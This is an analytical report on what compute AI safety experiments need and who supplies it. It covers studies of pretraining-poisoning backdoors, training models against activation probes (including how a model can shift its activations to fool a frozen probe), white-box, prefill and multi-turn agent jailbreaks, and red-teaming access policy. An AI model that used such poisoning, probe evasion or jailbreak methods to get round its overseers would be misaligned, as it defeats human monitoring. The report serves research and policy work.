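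The later study also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch to German, this time with less compute. The team took a half-trained 6.9B model from the open Pythia series and continued its training for a few hundred steps with poisoned examples mixed in. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples.

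This team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says both earlier studies showed that poison survives post-training, but only Zhang and colleagues tested this. The 2026 paper examines the more worrying possibility that poisoned web text can make an AI agent take a harmful action, such as running a command, even after the developer has given it all the usual agent training.

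### What the studies would cost on public machines

Three of the teams report how many GPU hours a single run took, so their figures can be used to check the formula. All three used Nvidia H100s, which are closely related to the chips in Alps.

| Study | Formula at the Apertus rate, GPU hours per run | Reported GPU hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues, 1.7B | 5,600 | 4,600 to 5,400 |
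| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | 20,600 | 15,632 |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9B | 20,700 | about 20,000 |

The formula's estimate is slightly high, which is the safer error in a grant application. O'Brien and colleagues performed about 8.3 operations per parameter and token, rather than the formula's six, because they recomputed some intermediate values to save memory. They still finished sooner than estimated because their GPUs ran efficiently.

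Zhang and colleagues provide a better guide to training speed on EuroHPC's older A100 chips than the Italian EngGPT2 project does. They reached 35% of the chip's theoretical peak, or about 0.39 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour, compared with 0.23 × 10¹⁸ for EngGPT2. The next table uses their rate for Leonardo, MeluXina and (as a rough approximation) LUMI, and the Apertus rate for MareNostrum 5. It covers only the pretraining runs behind each study's main results.

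| Study | Pretraining runs | FLOPs | Alps GPU hours | Alps grant | EuroHPC grants (2024 sizes) that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 2 models of 1.7B (one ordinary, one safe), 600 billion tokens each | 1.2 × 10²² | 11,000 | Small | All four machines |
| Sam and colleagues | 7 models of 1.7B, 600 billion tokens each | 4.3 × 10²² | 39,000 | Just above small | All except MeluXina |
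| Tice and colleagues | 3 new models of 6.9B, 550 billion tokens each | 6.8 × 10²² | 62,000 | Between small and large | Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 models of 0.6B to 7B, 100 billion tokens each | 7.0 × 10²² | 64,000 | Between small and large | Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 4 models of 6.9B on 500 billion tokens, then 8 final stages of 50 billion | 9.9 × 10²² | 90,000 | Between small and large | MareNostrum 5 |
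| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | 72 models of 0.6B to 13B, 10 to 40 tokens per parameter | 2.5 × 10²³ | 229,000 | Between small and large | None |

The table's row for Maini and colleagues assumes the 600 billion tokens per model that Sam and colleagues used for the same recipe. Sam and colleagues tested four start times with and without the special tag, which makes seven distinct models rather than eight because the safe-only model is the same in both sets. The count for O'Brien and colleagues comes from the list of models they released. Zhang and colleagues trained models with seven kinds or doses of poison at five sizes, and the table adds a clean model at each size.

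Five of the six studies fall between 32,000 and 500,000 GPU hours, the range in which the Alps rules are least clear. One of the five is only just too big for a small grant, and none of the six comes near the 500,000 hours that the large calls are meant for. EuroHPC's academic track suits this kind of work better. Even the study with 72 models would fit the range for a Regular Access project on JUPITER, if the team could wait four months for a decision.

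The projects used more compute than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments together took about 1.75 × 10²³ FLOPs, two and a half times the figure for the main runs. On Alps that would take about 160,000 GPU hours. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. That is about $7 for each GPU hour that went into the released models, so the contract probably paid for a good deal of trial training too. Generating synthetic text takes additional compute. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8B model, as Maini and colleagues did, takes about 1,500 GPU hours at the ceiling rate and realistically several times as many.

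A careful design can bring the cost down again:

- The seven models of Sam and colleagues include several that begin with identical safe-only training. If those models shared that stage, the total would fall from 39,000 to about 30,000 GPU hours, which fits within a small Alps grant.
- Tice and colleagues took their ordinary pretrained model from O'Brien and colleagues, who had published it. This saved most of a fourth run.
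- The 13B models were only nine of the 72 in the near-constant study, but they account for almost three quarters of its compute. Without them, the other 63 models would take about 63,000 GPU hours.

A group with one small grant could also repeat the central comparison of *Deep Ignorance*. Training one filtered and one unfiltered model would take 31,264 GPU hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached. That is 98% of the grant, so the group would have almost no GPU hours left to redo a failed run.

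### Whose computers trained the models

Researchers can't run these experiments with only an API or a finished model, so if public compute decides what European researchers study, the effect should be easiest to see in this kind of work.

| Study | Where the researchers worked | Whose compute |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, Meta, Google DeepMind | An "industry cluster" |
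| Maini and colleagues and Sam and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon and the US companies DatologyAI and (for the first study) Gray Swan AI | 32 H100s per run in the second study, owner not named |
| O'Brien and colleagues | EleutherAI (a non-profit), UK AI Security Institute, Oxford | Commercial contract for pretraining, GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave for the filters, British public machine Isambard for the attacks |
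| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, ETH Zurich | British public machine Baskerville for the Pythia experiments; also credits the public Isambard-AI; owner not named for the 72 models |
| Tice and colleagues | Geodesic Research (a Cambridge non-profit project), Cambridge, Oxford, UK AI Security Institute | Isambard, with private support |
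| The study of comments on values by Minder and colleagues | EPFL and partners | Alps |

A researcher in Zurich could do this work without a Swiss machine. Javier Rando, who later contributed to Apertus, probably got the compute for both poisoning studies through companies. Rando listed ETH Zurich and Meta as affiliations on the first study, and ETH Zurich and Anthropic on the second. For the second, Rando designed and ran the experiments with the 72 models, with advice from two Anthropic researchers. Those runs therefore most likely used Anthropic's machines, although the paper credits only the British ones.

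The first study appeared in October 2024, too early for the Swiss AI Initiative to have helped much. CSCS had inaugurated Alps only a month before, and the first large call, which invited safety proposals, came four months later. EuroHPC's Leonardo was already running, and a grant of the size available in 2024 would just about have covered the main runs. But Swiss access to EuroHPC was uncertain at the time, and a company that provides a cluster also provides colleagues and engineers.

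Among the studies that name their machines, three used Britain's public machines, one used Alps and none used EuroHPC. EuroHPC has far more computing hours to allocate than Alps, so available hours alone don't seem to explain this. Each of the three studies that used British machines had at least one author at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. As far as these papers show, the EU's supercomputers have no comparable institute among their regular users. Public compute seems to lead to safety research when someone nearby already wants to do it.

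These studies are a small, hand-picked group, so the absence of EuroHPC could be due to chance. A count of all controlled pretraining studies by the machine they used would be much better evidence, and anyone could compile it from the papers' acknowledgements.

The studies from Carnegie Mellon also show that a safety group can start without a supercomputer. Sam and colleagues trained each model on 32 GPUs in about a week, and a well-equipped university could train two or three such models on its own machines. Public allocations matter when a team wants to train several variants of a model with 7 billion parameters or more, or to repeat the training with enough random seeds to tell whether a result was due to chance.

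### Whether the results hold for larger models

The largest single run in these studies took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Training Apertus 70B took about 300 times as much, and Apertus is not a frontier model. A sceptic could say that academics are learning how to make small models safe, and that this knowledge is not urgently needed.

The poisoning studies give the best evidence that results from small models may apply to larger ones. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly the same from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training. This pattern may well continue in larger models. If it does, they are easier to poison, because they are trained on more of the web and an attacker has more places to hide the same 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues cite three earlier studies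 that found larger models more vulnerable and one that found no clear link. Their own results were mixed, and size had a clear effect only for the attack that reveals private prompts.

There is much less evidence about how model size affects interventions that try to make a model safer. Tice and colleagues cite work suggesting that what a model picks up in pretraining becomes harder to change as models and datasets grow, which would make their method more effective at scale. The results of Minder and colleagues are consistent with this, since the timing of the comments mattered far more in their 3B models, which also had more training data, than in their 1.7B ones. But such a large difference between two small sizes is also a reason for caution, because extrapolating from the 1.7B models would have given a badly wrong estimate of the effect.

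Two differences in training also give reason to doubt that these results would hold at frontier size. The teams used fairly simple post-training, while leading developers now add long stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Tice and colleagues say they don't know whether the influence of pretraining would survive this. The 72 poisoned models were also trained on only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Apertus 70B was trained on more than 200 and Apertus 8B on nearly 1,900. Since clean training can weaken a backdoor, a model that trains for so much longer might lose it, especially if most of the poison comes early.

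The biggest problem for *Deep Ignorance* may be that its results might not transfer to far more capable models. A 6.9B model trained without text about dangerous viruses can't work out much about them. A far more capable model might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, or look it up and understand what it finds. Nobody has published a test of this. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none has said precisely what it removed or how well this worked. Companies may therefore already have some of the evidence on transfer.

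European supercomputers could extend the public evidence to larger models. Training a 70B model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 535,000 GPU hours on Alps at the ceiling rate, roughly the size of one large grant. One such model might be enough for a backdoor study, since it can serve as its own control, and it would extend the test of the 250-document finding from 13 billion parameters to 70 billion. A filtering study at the same size needs two models and more than a million GPU hours, an eighth of everything the initiative awarded in its third large call. Adding harmless backdoors to large training runs that developers already plan would take less additional compute. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2024, and the Apertus team has done it.

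## Attacks and fine-tuning on open-weight models

The controlled pretraining study that needs the least compute would take about 11,000 GPU hours on Alps. Researchers can do a lot of safety work with less than a hundredth of that compute if they start from a model that a company has already trained. They can change how the model behaves, attack it, and check whether the change survives.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) covers all three steps. It comes from researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. A Swiss–German team like this could apply for time on Alps, but the study needed very little compute.

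### Training a model against its own probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the text has some property, such as being harmful. Researchers mostly use probes to monitor models, but the Zurich and Tübingen team used them to train one. Ordinary safety training rewards answers that look good, and a capable model may learn to produce such answers without any deeper change. A training signal based on the model's activations might be harder to satisfy superficially.

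The usual objection to training a model against a probe is that the model will learn to evade it. The model would then still misbehave, and its developers could no longer use the probe to detect this.

The simplest probe in the study multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score z, which is positive when the text looks harmful. Each token the model writes incurs a penalty:

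penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

The penalty is zero when z is −1 or lower. A second term discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests. Training adjusts only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones, which stay fixed.

Suppose harmful text scores +2 and harmless text −2. The model can avoid the penalty by writing harmless text, but it can also shift its activations so that every score falls by 3. Harmful text then scores −1 and harmless text −5, so the penalty is zero and the model is as harmful as before. This is essentially what happened when the team kept the probe fixed, or "frozen".

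Refitting the probe to the model's current activations after every training step solved this. In the example, the new boundary would fall near −3 on the old scale, between the two kinds of text, and harmful text would incur a penalty again. Shifting all the activations now helps only briefly, so the model has to change what it writes.

The team tested this on Llama 3 8B, after removing its tendency to refuse, and on Mistral 7B, whose developers never trained it to refuse. Another model then scored the answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful):

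| Model | Plain request | Gradient attack | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Trained against a frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Trained against an updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trained against 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Original Llama 3 8B, with its refusals | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
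| Trained against a frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Trained against an updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Trained against 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The 16 probes are non-linear, and text counts as harmful if any of them flags it. All the trained models in the table kept at least 95% of their average score on three general benchmarks.

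The models did not learn to refuse harmful requests, and at most 1% of their answers to such requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. Mistral's score of 0.01 therefore partly reflects its tendency to produce broken text when it gets a harmful request.

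The honesty results don't have this problem. The team trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model stayed honest in 47% of cases before training, 63% after training against single linear probes and 75% with the best set of probes, and its answers remained coherent. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team picked the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints using the same 100 prompts it used to measure honesty.

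The objection about losing the probe was also wrong here, at least for simple monitoring. A new linear probe told harmful from harmless answers about as well after training as before. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% before training.

### How easily the new behaviour breaks

The gradient attack in the table was a weak test. It made even the unprotected models less harmful, lowering Llama's score from 0.76 to 0.34, perhaps because the odd text it adds disrupts a model that would have complied anyway. The prefill attack is a more informative test. It raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59 but barely affected the version trained against 16 probes. That version also withstood the standard method for removing refusals, presumably because it rarely refuses.

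Fine-tuning undid the probe training. After the models were fine-tuned on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the score of the version with 16 probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama reached only 0.12. (A newer judge model did the scoring here, so the starting value of 0.09 differs slightly from the table.) A company could therefore remove the protection by accident when adapting the probe-trained model for customer service. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model became unsafe, including the original Llama.

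The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted fine-tuning on harmful text after 10,000 steps, while this attack succeeded in 75. The comparison is inexact because one study removed knowledge and the other changed behaviour, but it suggests that pretraining experiments, though much more expensive, can produce safeguards that are harder to remove. Safety added with a small adapter may be as easy to remove with another adapter as it was to add.

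### What the probe study cost

The study doesn't report GPU hours or who supplied the compute, but its settings allow a rough estimate. Each training run in the harmfulness experiments had 50 steps, with 16 answers of up to 256 tokens per step, or at most about 205,000 tokens. Generating and training on these would take less than a minute on one Alps chip at the Apertus rate of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU hour. Rereading the 1,500 example answers to update the probe after every step would take longer, perhaps a quarter of an hour in total if the answers average 200 tokens.

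The attacks used more compute than the training. The team limited the gradient attack to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If that limit applied to each prompt, attacking one model with 40 prompts took up to 3.6 GPU hours at the same rate, and attacking all 19 models in the full comparison took about 70. The real total was probably several times higher, because attacks use chips less efficiently than training does, but it would still be around 1% of a small Alps grant.

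The paper acknowledges funding from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, an EU-funded research network called ELSA, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Tübingen AI Center and a Max Planck graduate school. It doesn't acknowledge Alps or EuroHPC, which both require users to do so, so the team probably used neither. European public money helped pay for this research, but apparently by supporting people rather than providing supercomputer time.

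### Why white-box attacks need weights, and what they cost

A black-box attacker has to guess which change to a prompt might help. A typical white-box attack uses gradients, which require the weights, to pick promising changes. It then tests a batch, keeps the best one and starts again. The cost is roughly:

C ≈ P × S × K × 2 × N × L

Here P is the number of harmful requests, S the number of search steps for each request, K the number of changes tested per step, N the number of parameters and L the length of the text in tokens. Doubling any of them doubles the computation.

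*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute these attacks use on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It tested about 130 changes per step on texts of about 100 tokens, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per step on an 8B model. At the Apertus rate on Alps, a search with 500 steps for each of 200 requests would take about 19 GPU hours on an 8B model, about 165 on a 70B model and about 2,400 on a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token.

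In practice, attacks take much longer than the formula's estimates. One run by Ehghaghi and colleagues, with 200 requests and only ten steps, took 3 to 10 GPU hours depending on the size of the model. By the formula, the largest model should have taken less than half an hour on an Alps chip. The Nvidia L40S cards they used are slower, but inefficiency probably explains most of the difference. Even if every estimate is twenty times too low, the search on the 70B model would use only about a tenth of a small Alps grant.

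Larger models were also harder to attack this way. Within one model family, the compute needed for the attack to succeed on half the requests was 20 times higher at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, a slightly larger increase than the one in size. For a much simpler attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 2.8, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest of these models. People who just want a harmful answer from a weakly defended model often don't need white-box access, so it is most useful for finding out why a model fails or how well a defence works.

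An attacker can also use a small open model to search for an attack, then try it on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues searched on a 0.5B model and tried the result on an 8B model. The attack worked on 15% of requests, and searching longer on the small model soon stopped helping.

The team acknowledges resources from the governments of Ontario and Canada, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, and companies that sponsor the Vector Institute in Toronto. Each job ran on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. The gradient attacks on the study's main set of requests, across nine models and ten random seeds, took between 270 and 900 GPU hours.

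### Attackers who adapt and keep searching

Most defences look strong against attacks their developers already knew about, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence first and designs an attack around it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced those defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

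Those results are a good reason to doubt the low scores in the probe study. Its attacks took no account of the probes, so the team says the results cannot establish that the models are secure. The team also cites earlier work in which attackers defeated activation-based defences by optimising against them directly. An adaptive test of probe-trained models would be a natural next project, and another group could start now because the checkpoints are public.

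A longer search can also change the result. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that the hardest request took 6 to 926 rounds to succeed, depending on which of 40 models it targeted. A study that stops after ten attempts will therefore count some breakable requests as safe. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that longer attack sequences were a main reason for success against four small open-weight models.

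More compute helps here only up to a point. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten steps per request. At their settings, the probe study's limit of 10¹⁷ FLOPs would allow nearly 500, and a small grant on Alps could allow thousands. But the twelve defences failed because someone worked out how to attack them, and a compute allocation doesn't provide that expertise.

### How much memory each model size needs

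Most of these experiments need few GPU hours, so memory is often the tighter limit. As a rough estimate, the weights take 2 bytes per parameter. Running the model also requires storing intermediate values for every token of every conversation in progress. In Llama-type models, these take about 0.13 MB per token at 8 billion parameters and 0.33 MB at 70 billion.

Fine-tuning every parameter of a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the values that the usual optimizer stores. Training an adapter takes much less memory because only the adapter's parameters need the full 16 bytes. The adapters in the probe study had about 2% as many parameters as the 8B model. The table assumes 2% for all three model sizes and gives the minimum number of Alps nodes, each with 384 GB of GPU memory.

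| Task | 8 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | 16 GB (1 node) | 140 GB (1 node) | 2 TB (6 nodes) |
| Run 64 conversations of 2,000 tokens | 33 GB (1 node) | 180 GB (1 node) | Over 2 TB (at least 6 nodes) |
| Fine-tune with an adapter | 19 GB (1 node) | 160 GB (1 node) | 2.3 TB (7 nodes) |
| Fine-tune every parameter | 130 GB (1 node) | 1.1 TB (3 nodes) | 16 TB (42 nodes) |

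The fine-tuning figures are too low for real jobs because they leave out activations, which take more memory as texts get longer. The Apertus team needed at least eight nodes to train its 70B model, while the table lists three. A white-box attack needs gradients for the input but not for the weights, so its memory use is closer to that of running the model.

A university server with four 48 GB cards has 192 GB of GPU memory, enough for everything in the 8B column, although full fine-tuning would be tight. It can also run a 70B model and perhaps train a small adapter for it on short texts. Full fine-tuning of the 70B model, or any work on a trillion-parameter model, requires several servers with very fast connections between them. Few university groups have these, so public machines become useful for this work.

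The best open-weight models are well past this point. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 2 bytes each, the weights fill 16 Alps nodes, or 64 GPUs. A small grant of 32,000 GPU hours would keep the model loaded for about three weeks. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would let the model fit on four nodes and make the grant last nearly twelve weeks, but the researchers would then be testing a slightly different model.

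### The case for relying on open weights

If companies give away models like Kimi, Europe may not need to train its own for safety research. The best open-weight models are fairly close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

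In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for the slightly older GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations.

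These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

Even with a ten-month gap, these models are far ahead of Apertus, so they are better for studying behaviours that only capable models show. The 6 million GPU hours used for Apertus 70B equal 187 small grants, each enough to run Kimi for three weeks. The experiments on probes and white-box attacks also used models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, or versions derived from them, and none used Apertus.

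### What the downloads leave out

Kimi, Llama and Qwen come without their pretraining data, so nobody outside Alibaba can check whether Qwen3-14B's data included the questions in the honesty test, or which texts led it to give in under pressure. Withholding the data also makes backdoors harder to find. As few as 250 documents may be enough to plant one, and a user who has only the weights and doesn't know the trigger will struggle to detect it. With Apertus, researchers can at least search the training text for suspicious patterns.

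Most releases also lack checkpoints. Ehghaghi and colleagues showed why these matter by attacking Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage of post-training. The first stage made it much safer, but later stages undid part of the gain. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage and 90% after the last. Someone with only the final model would conclude that its safety training was weak from the start.

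Researchers who rely on downloaded models also depend on decisions made in China and the United States, where the leading open-weight models come from. Companies there can stop releasing weights, either by choice or because a government tells them to. Researchers could keep working with the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier, and studies of the newest capabilities would suffer first.

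These are good arguments for having fully open models, but weaker ones for requiring a European public project to train them, because OLMo, an American model family, also comes with data and checkpoints. A European model does give local researchers a better chance of adding experiments to the next training run. For attacks, probes and fine-tuning, however, strong open-weight models from companies are usually the better choice.

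Public computing time could help academics study more capable models. The probe study appeared in 2026 but used models released from 2023 to 2025, none with more than 14 billion parameters. This was a reasonable choice, because small, familiar models need less computing power and make results easier to compare. But it means that the models academics study can be years behind the frontier, even when the best ones they could download are only three months behind. Repeating the probe study on Kimi would take at least 16 Alps nodes and would show whether a far more capable model is better at evading its probes.

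## Tests of commercial models through their APIs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights or training data of their best models, so academics can study those models only through APIs.

### What a researcher can see

Every API returns the model's answer. Some also return the probabilities of the tokens the model considered, but few return its full reasoning.

Companies also decide which settings a user may change. For their study of AI agents, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues wanted each model to always output its most probable next token, which makes results easier to repeat. The API for GPT-5.1 did not allow this, so the same prompt could produce a different answer each time.

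Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a request is refused, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the request, or the user interface cut off the reply. They also want access to a fixed version of each model, because a company can change or retire a model while a study is under way.

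### How conversations lead agents to break rules

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web or send emails. Researchers usually test whether agents will help with crime by making a single harmful request and recording what the agent does. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user spreads the request over several messages. Two of the five authors work at EPFL and one in Tübingen.

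Their system, STING, automates the attacker. A planning model creates a harmless-looking character and splits the harmful task into steps. If the task is to get a fake video of a politician published, the character might be a radio host reconstructing a moment that listeners claim to have heard. A second model writes this character's messages to the agent. Two judge models check each reply, one for refusals and one for whether the agent has completed the current step. The attacker then rephrases its request or moves on. STING tries up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns each.

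The tasks came from AgentHarm, an existing test with simulated tools. The score is the percentage of hand-written checks the agent passes, such as whether it used the right tools in the right order, so a lower score means a safer agent.

| Agent | Single request | STING, up to ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (open-weight) | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
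| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

Scores for three of the five models roughly doubled. Part of the increase probably comes from the number of attempts, because the team counted the best result from up to ten plans. But more attempts don't guarantee a higher score. An older multi-turn method designed for chatbots had up to five plans per task and did worse than the single request on every model. The sample is also smaller than the 176 prompts suggest, because they consist of 44 tasks, each worded four ways.

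Talokar and colleagues also measured how quickly attacks succeeded against each model. They took the share of prompts that had succeeded after one plan, after two, and so on up to ten, and added up the ten shares. Suppose half the prompts eventually succeed against each of two models. If they all succeed on the first plan against one model and on the tenth against the other, the totals are 5 and 0.5, although the ordinary success rate is 50% for both. This measure suits API research because every extra attempt costs money.

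Earlier research had found that chatbots are easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data, but the agents showed no consistent pattern like this across seven languages. GPT-5.1 completed every step of at least one plan for 44% of the prompts in English and for 47% to 53% in the other languages. The figure rose to 77% when a prompt counted as successful if it worked in any of the seven languages. That total combines seven separate runs, so it reflects seven times as many attempts as well as any effect of language, though EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules* describes a similar finding as the effect of switching languages between stages of an attack.

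The agent was given a short instruction to refuse if the conversation revealed a harmful plan. In English, this lowered the harmful score by 14% for GPT-5.1 and by 41% for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered the score on harmless tasks by less than 3% for both. Any business that builds an agent on these models could add the same instruction.

### What the test cost

The main cost of an API study is usually the tokens:

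cost = tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written

Long conversations are expensive because the model rereads everything so far at each turn. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the agent, then over ten turns the agent writes 5,000 tokens but reads 50,000. At an assumed price of $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, one plan costs about 11 cents. Trying ten plans for each of the 176 prompts costs about $200 per language, or $1,400 for all seven.

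The team stopped as soon as a plan succeeded, which saved some of this cost. But more than half the English prompts never succeeded against GPT-5.1, so they used all ten plans. Tool use can also multiply the cost, because the agent may reread the conversation after each tool call. A few thousand dollars per commercial model is therefore a reasonable budget. A grant of GPU hours can't pay API fees, so the group needs ordinary research money or credits from the company.

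### Whether public compute could have replaced the access

Public compute could not have replaced access to GPT-5.1, Gemini or Claude for testing. If the team had tested only the two open-weight models, it would have concluded that spreading a request over a conversation doubles the harm. But for Gemini 3 Flash the increase was 11%, and the margins of error overlap.

On the attacking side, only the planner, Gemini 3 Pro, was a commercial model. The attacker and both judges were copies of Qwen3-Next, which the team ran on four A100 chips. When the team replaced Gemini with a much smaller open model and also used a smaller attacker and judges, the average score against Qwen3-Next fell from 69.7 to 58.8. Using smaller models only for the attacker and judges made almost no difference, so the planner matters most. A large open-weight model on a public machine might plan as well as Gemini did,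 and the group would then depend on companies only for the models under test.

Other API research depends less on commercial models. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the University of Duisburg-Essen studied whether people cheat more when they can delegate a task to a machine, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. Honesty fell to 12–16% when people could give the machine a goal without explicitly telling it to cheat, Neuroscience News reports. AI models also followed dishonest instructions more often than human helpers did. An open-weight model with the same interface would probably have worked for the experiments on people, and running it would take little compute. But researchers would have to test a particular commercial assistant to learn how often it follows dishonest instructions.

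*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can identify the people behind anonymous online accounts at a scale that used to be too expensive. Refusals may offer limited protection, because much of the work looks like ordinary use, such as summarising a profile. An attacker could do the same with an open-weight model, so a researcher with public compute could study much of the threat without a company's help. With a fully open model, researchers could also search the training data to check whether the model is simply remembering posts from Reddit or Hacker News. They would still need the companies' help to find out whether a provider's monitoring detects such misuse.

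### Terms of service and account bans

Companies' rules can stop a study that researchers could easily afford. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects on the same model.

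According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by choosing milder topics or by sharing their findings only with people they know. Published research may therefore underestimate the most serious problems.

Some rules have since become more explicit. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that new terms for the social network X, which offers the chatbot Grok, forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read), effective 15 January 2026.

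A company can also withdraw a feature that a study relied on, such as token probabilities or fine-tuning. It may have a good security reason, especially if the study used the feature for an attack. But other researchers then can't repeat the experiment or check whether the company has solved the underlying problem.

A company also has less reason to welcome outsiders who look for jailbreaks if a reported jailbreak can lead to a dispute with the government. In June 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's models led to such a dispute with the US government. Anthropic called the incident a potential narrow jailbreak, according to Willison (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes worries that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

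### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its procedure for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour protects these researchers' accounts from suspension.

The idea comes from computer security, where the US Department of Justice already advises prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers. Longpre and colleagues extend it from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

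Criminals could claim to be researchers, and their prompts may look the same, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify. Alternatively, a company could keep its automatic bans but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vetting by universities seems better because it also takes the choice of researchers away from the company, and because an appeal helps only after a ban has stopped the research.

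### Company programmes in 2026

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The credits last 12 months and work on any publicly available model. Academics and non-profits can apply at any time, but OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year and issues the credits four to six weeks later. By the estimate above, $1,000 would pay for the EPFL test of GPT-5.1 in English and perhaps a few other languages, if the agent makes few tool calls.

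The programme's topics include misuse and red teaming, but participants must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI tells safety researchers who lose their accounts to appeal through its help centre. This is a weak version of the appeal process Longpre and colleagues proposed, and it includes no promise of legal protection.

A much larger OpenAI programme has a different purpose, which is to help researchers do science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announces free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. A safety group might benefit from this, but free access doesn't give it permission to attack the model.

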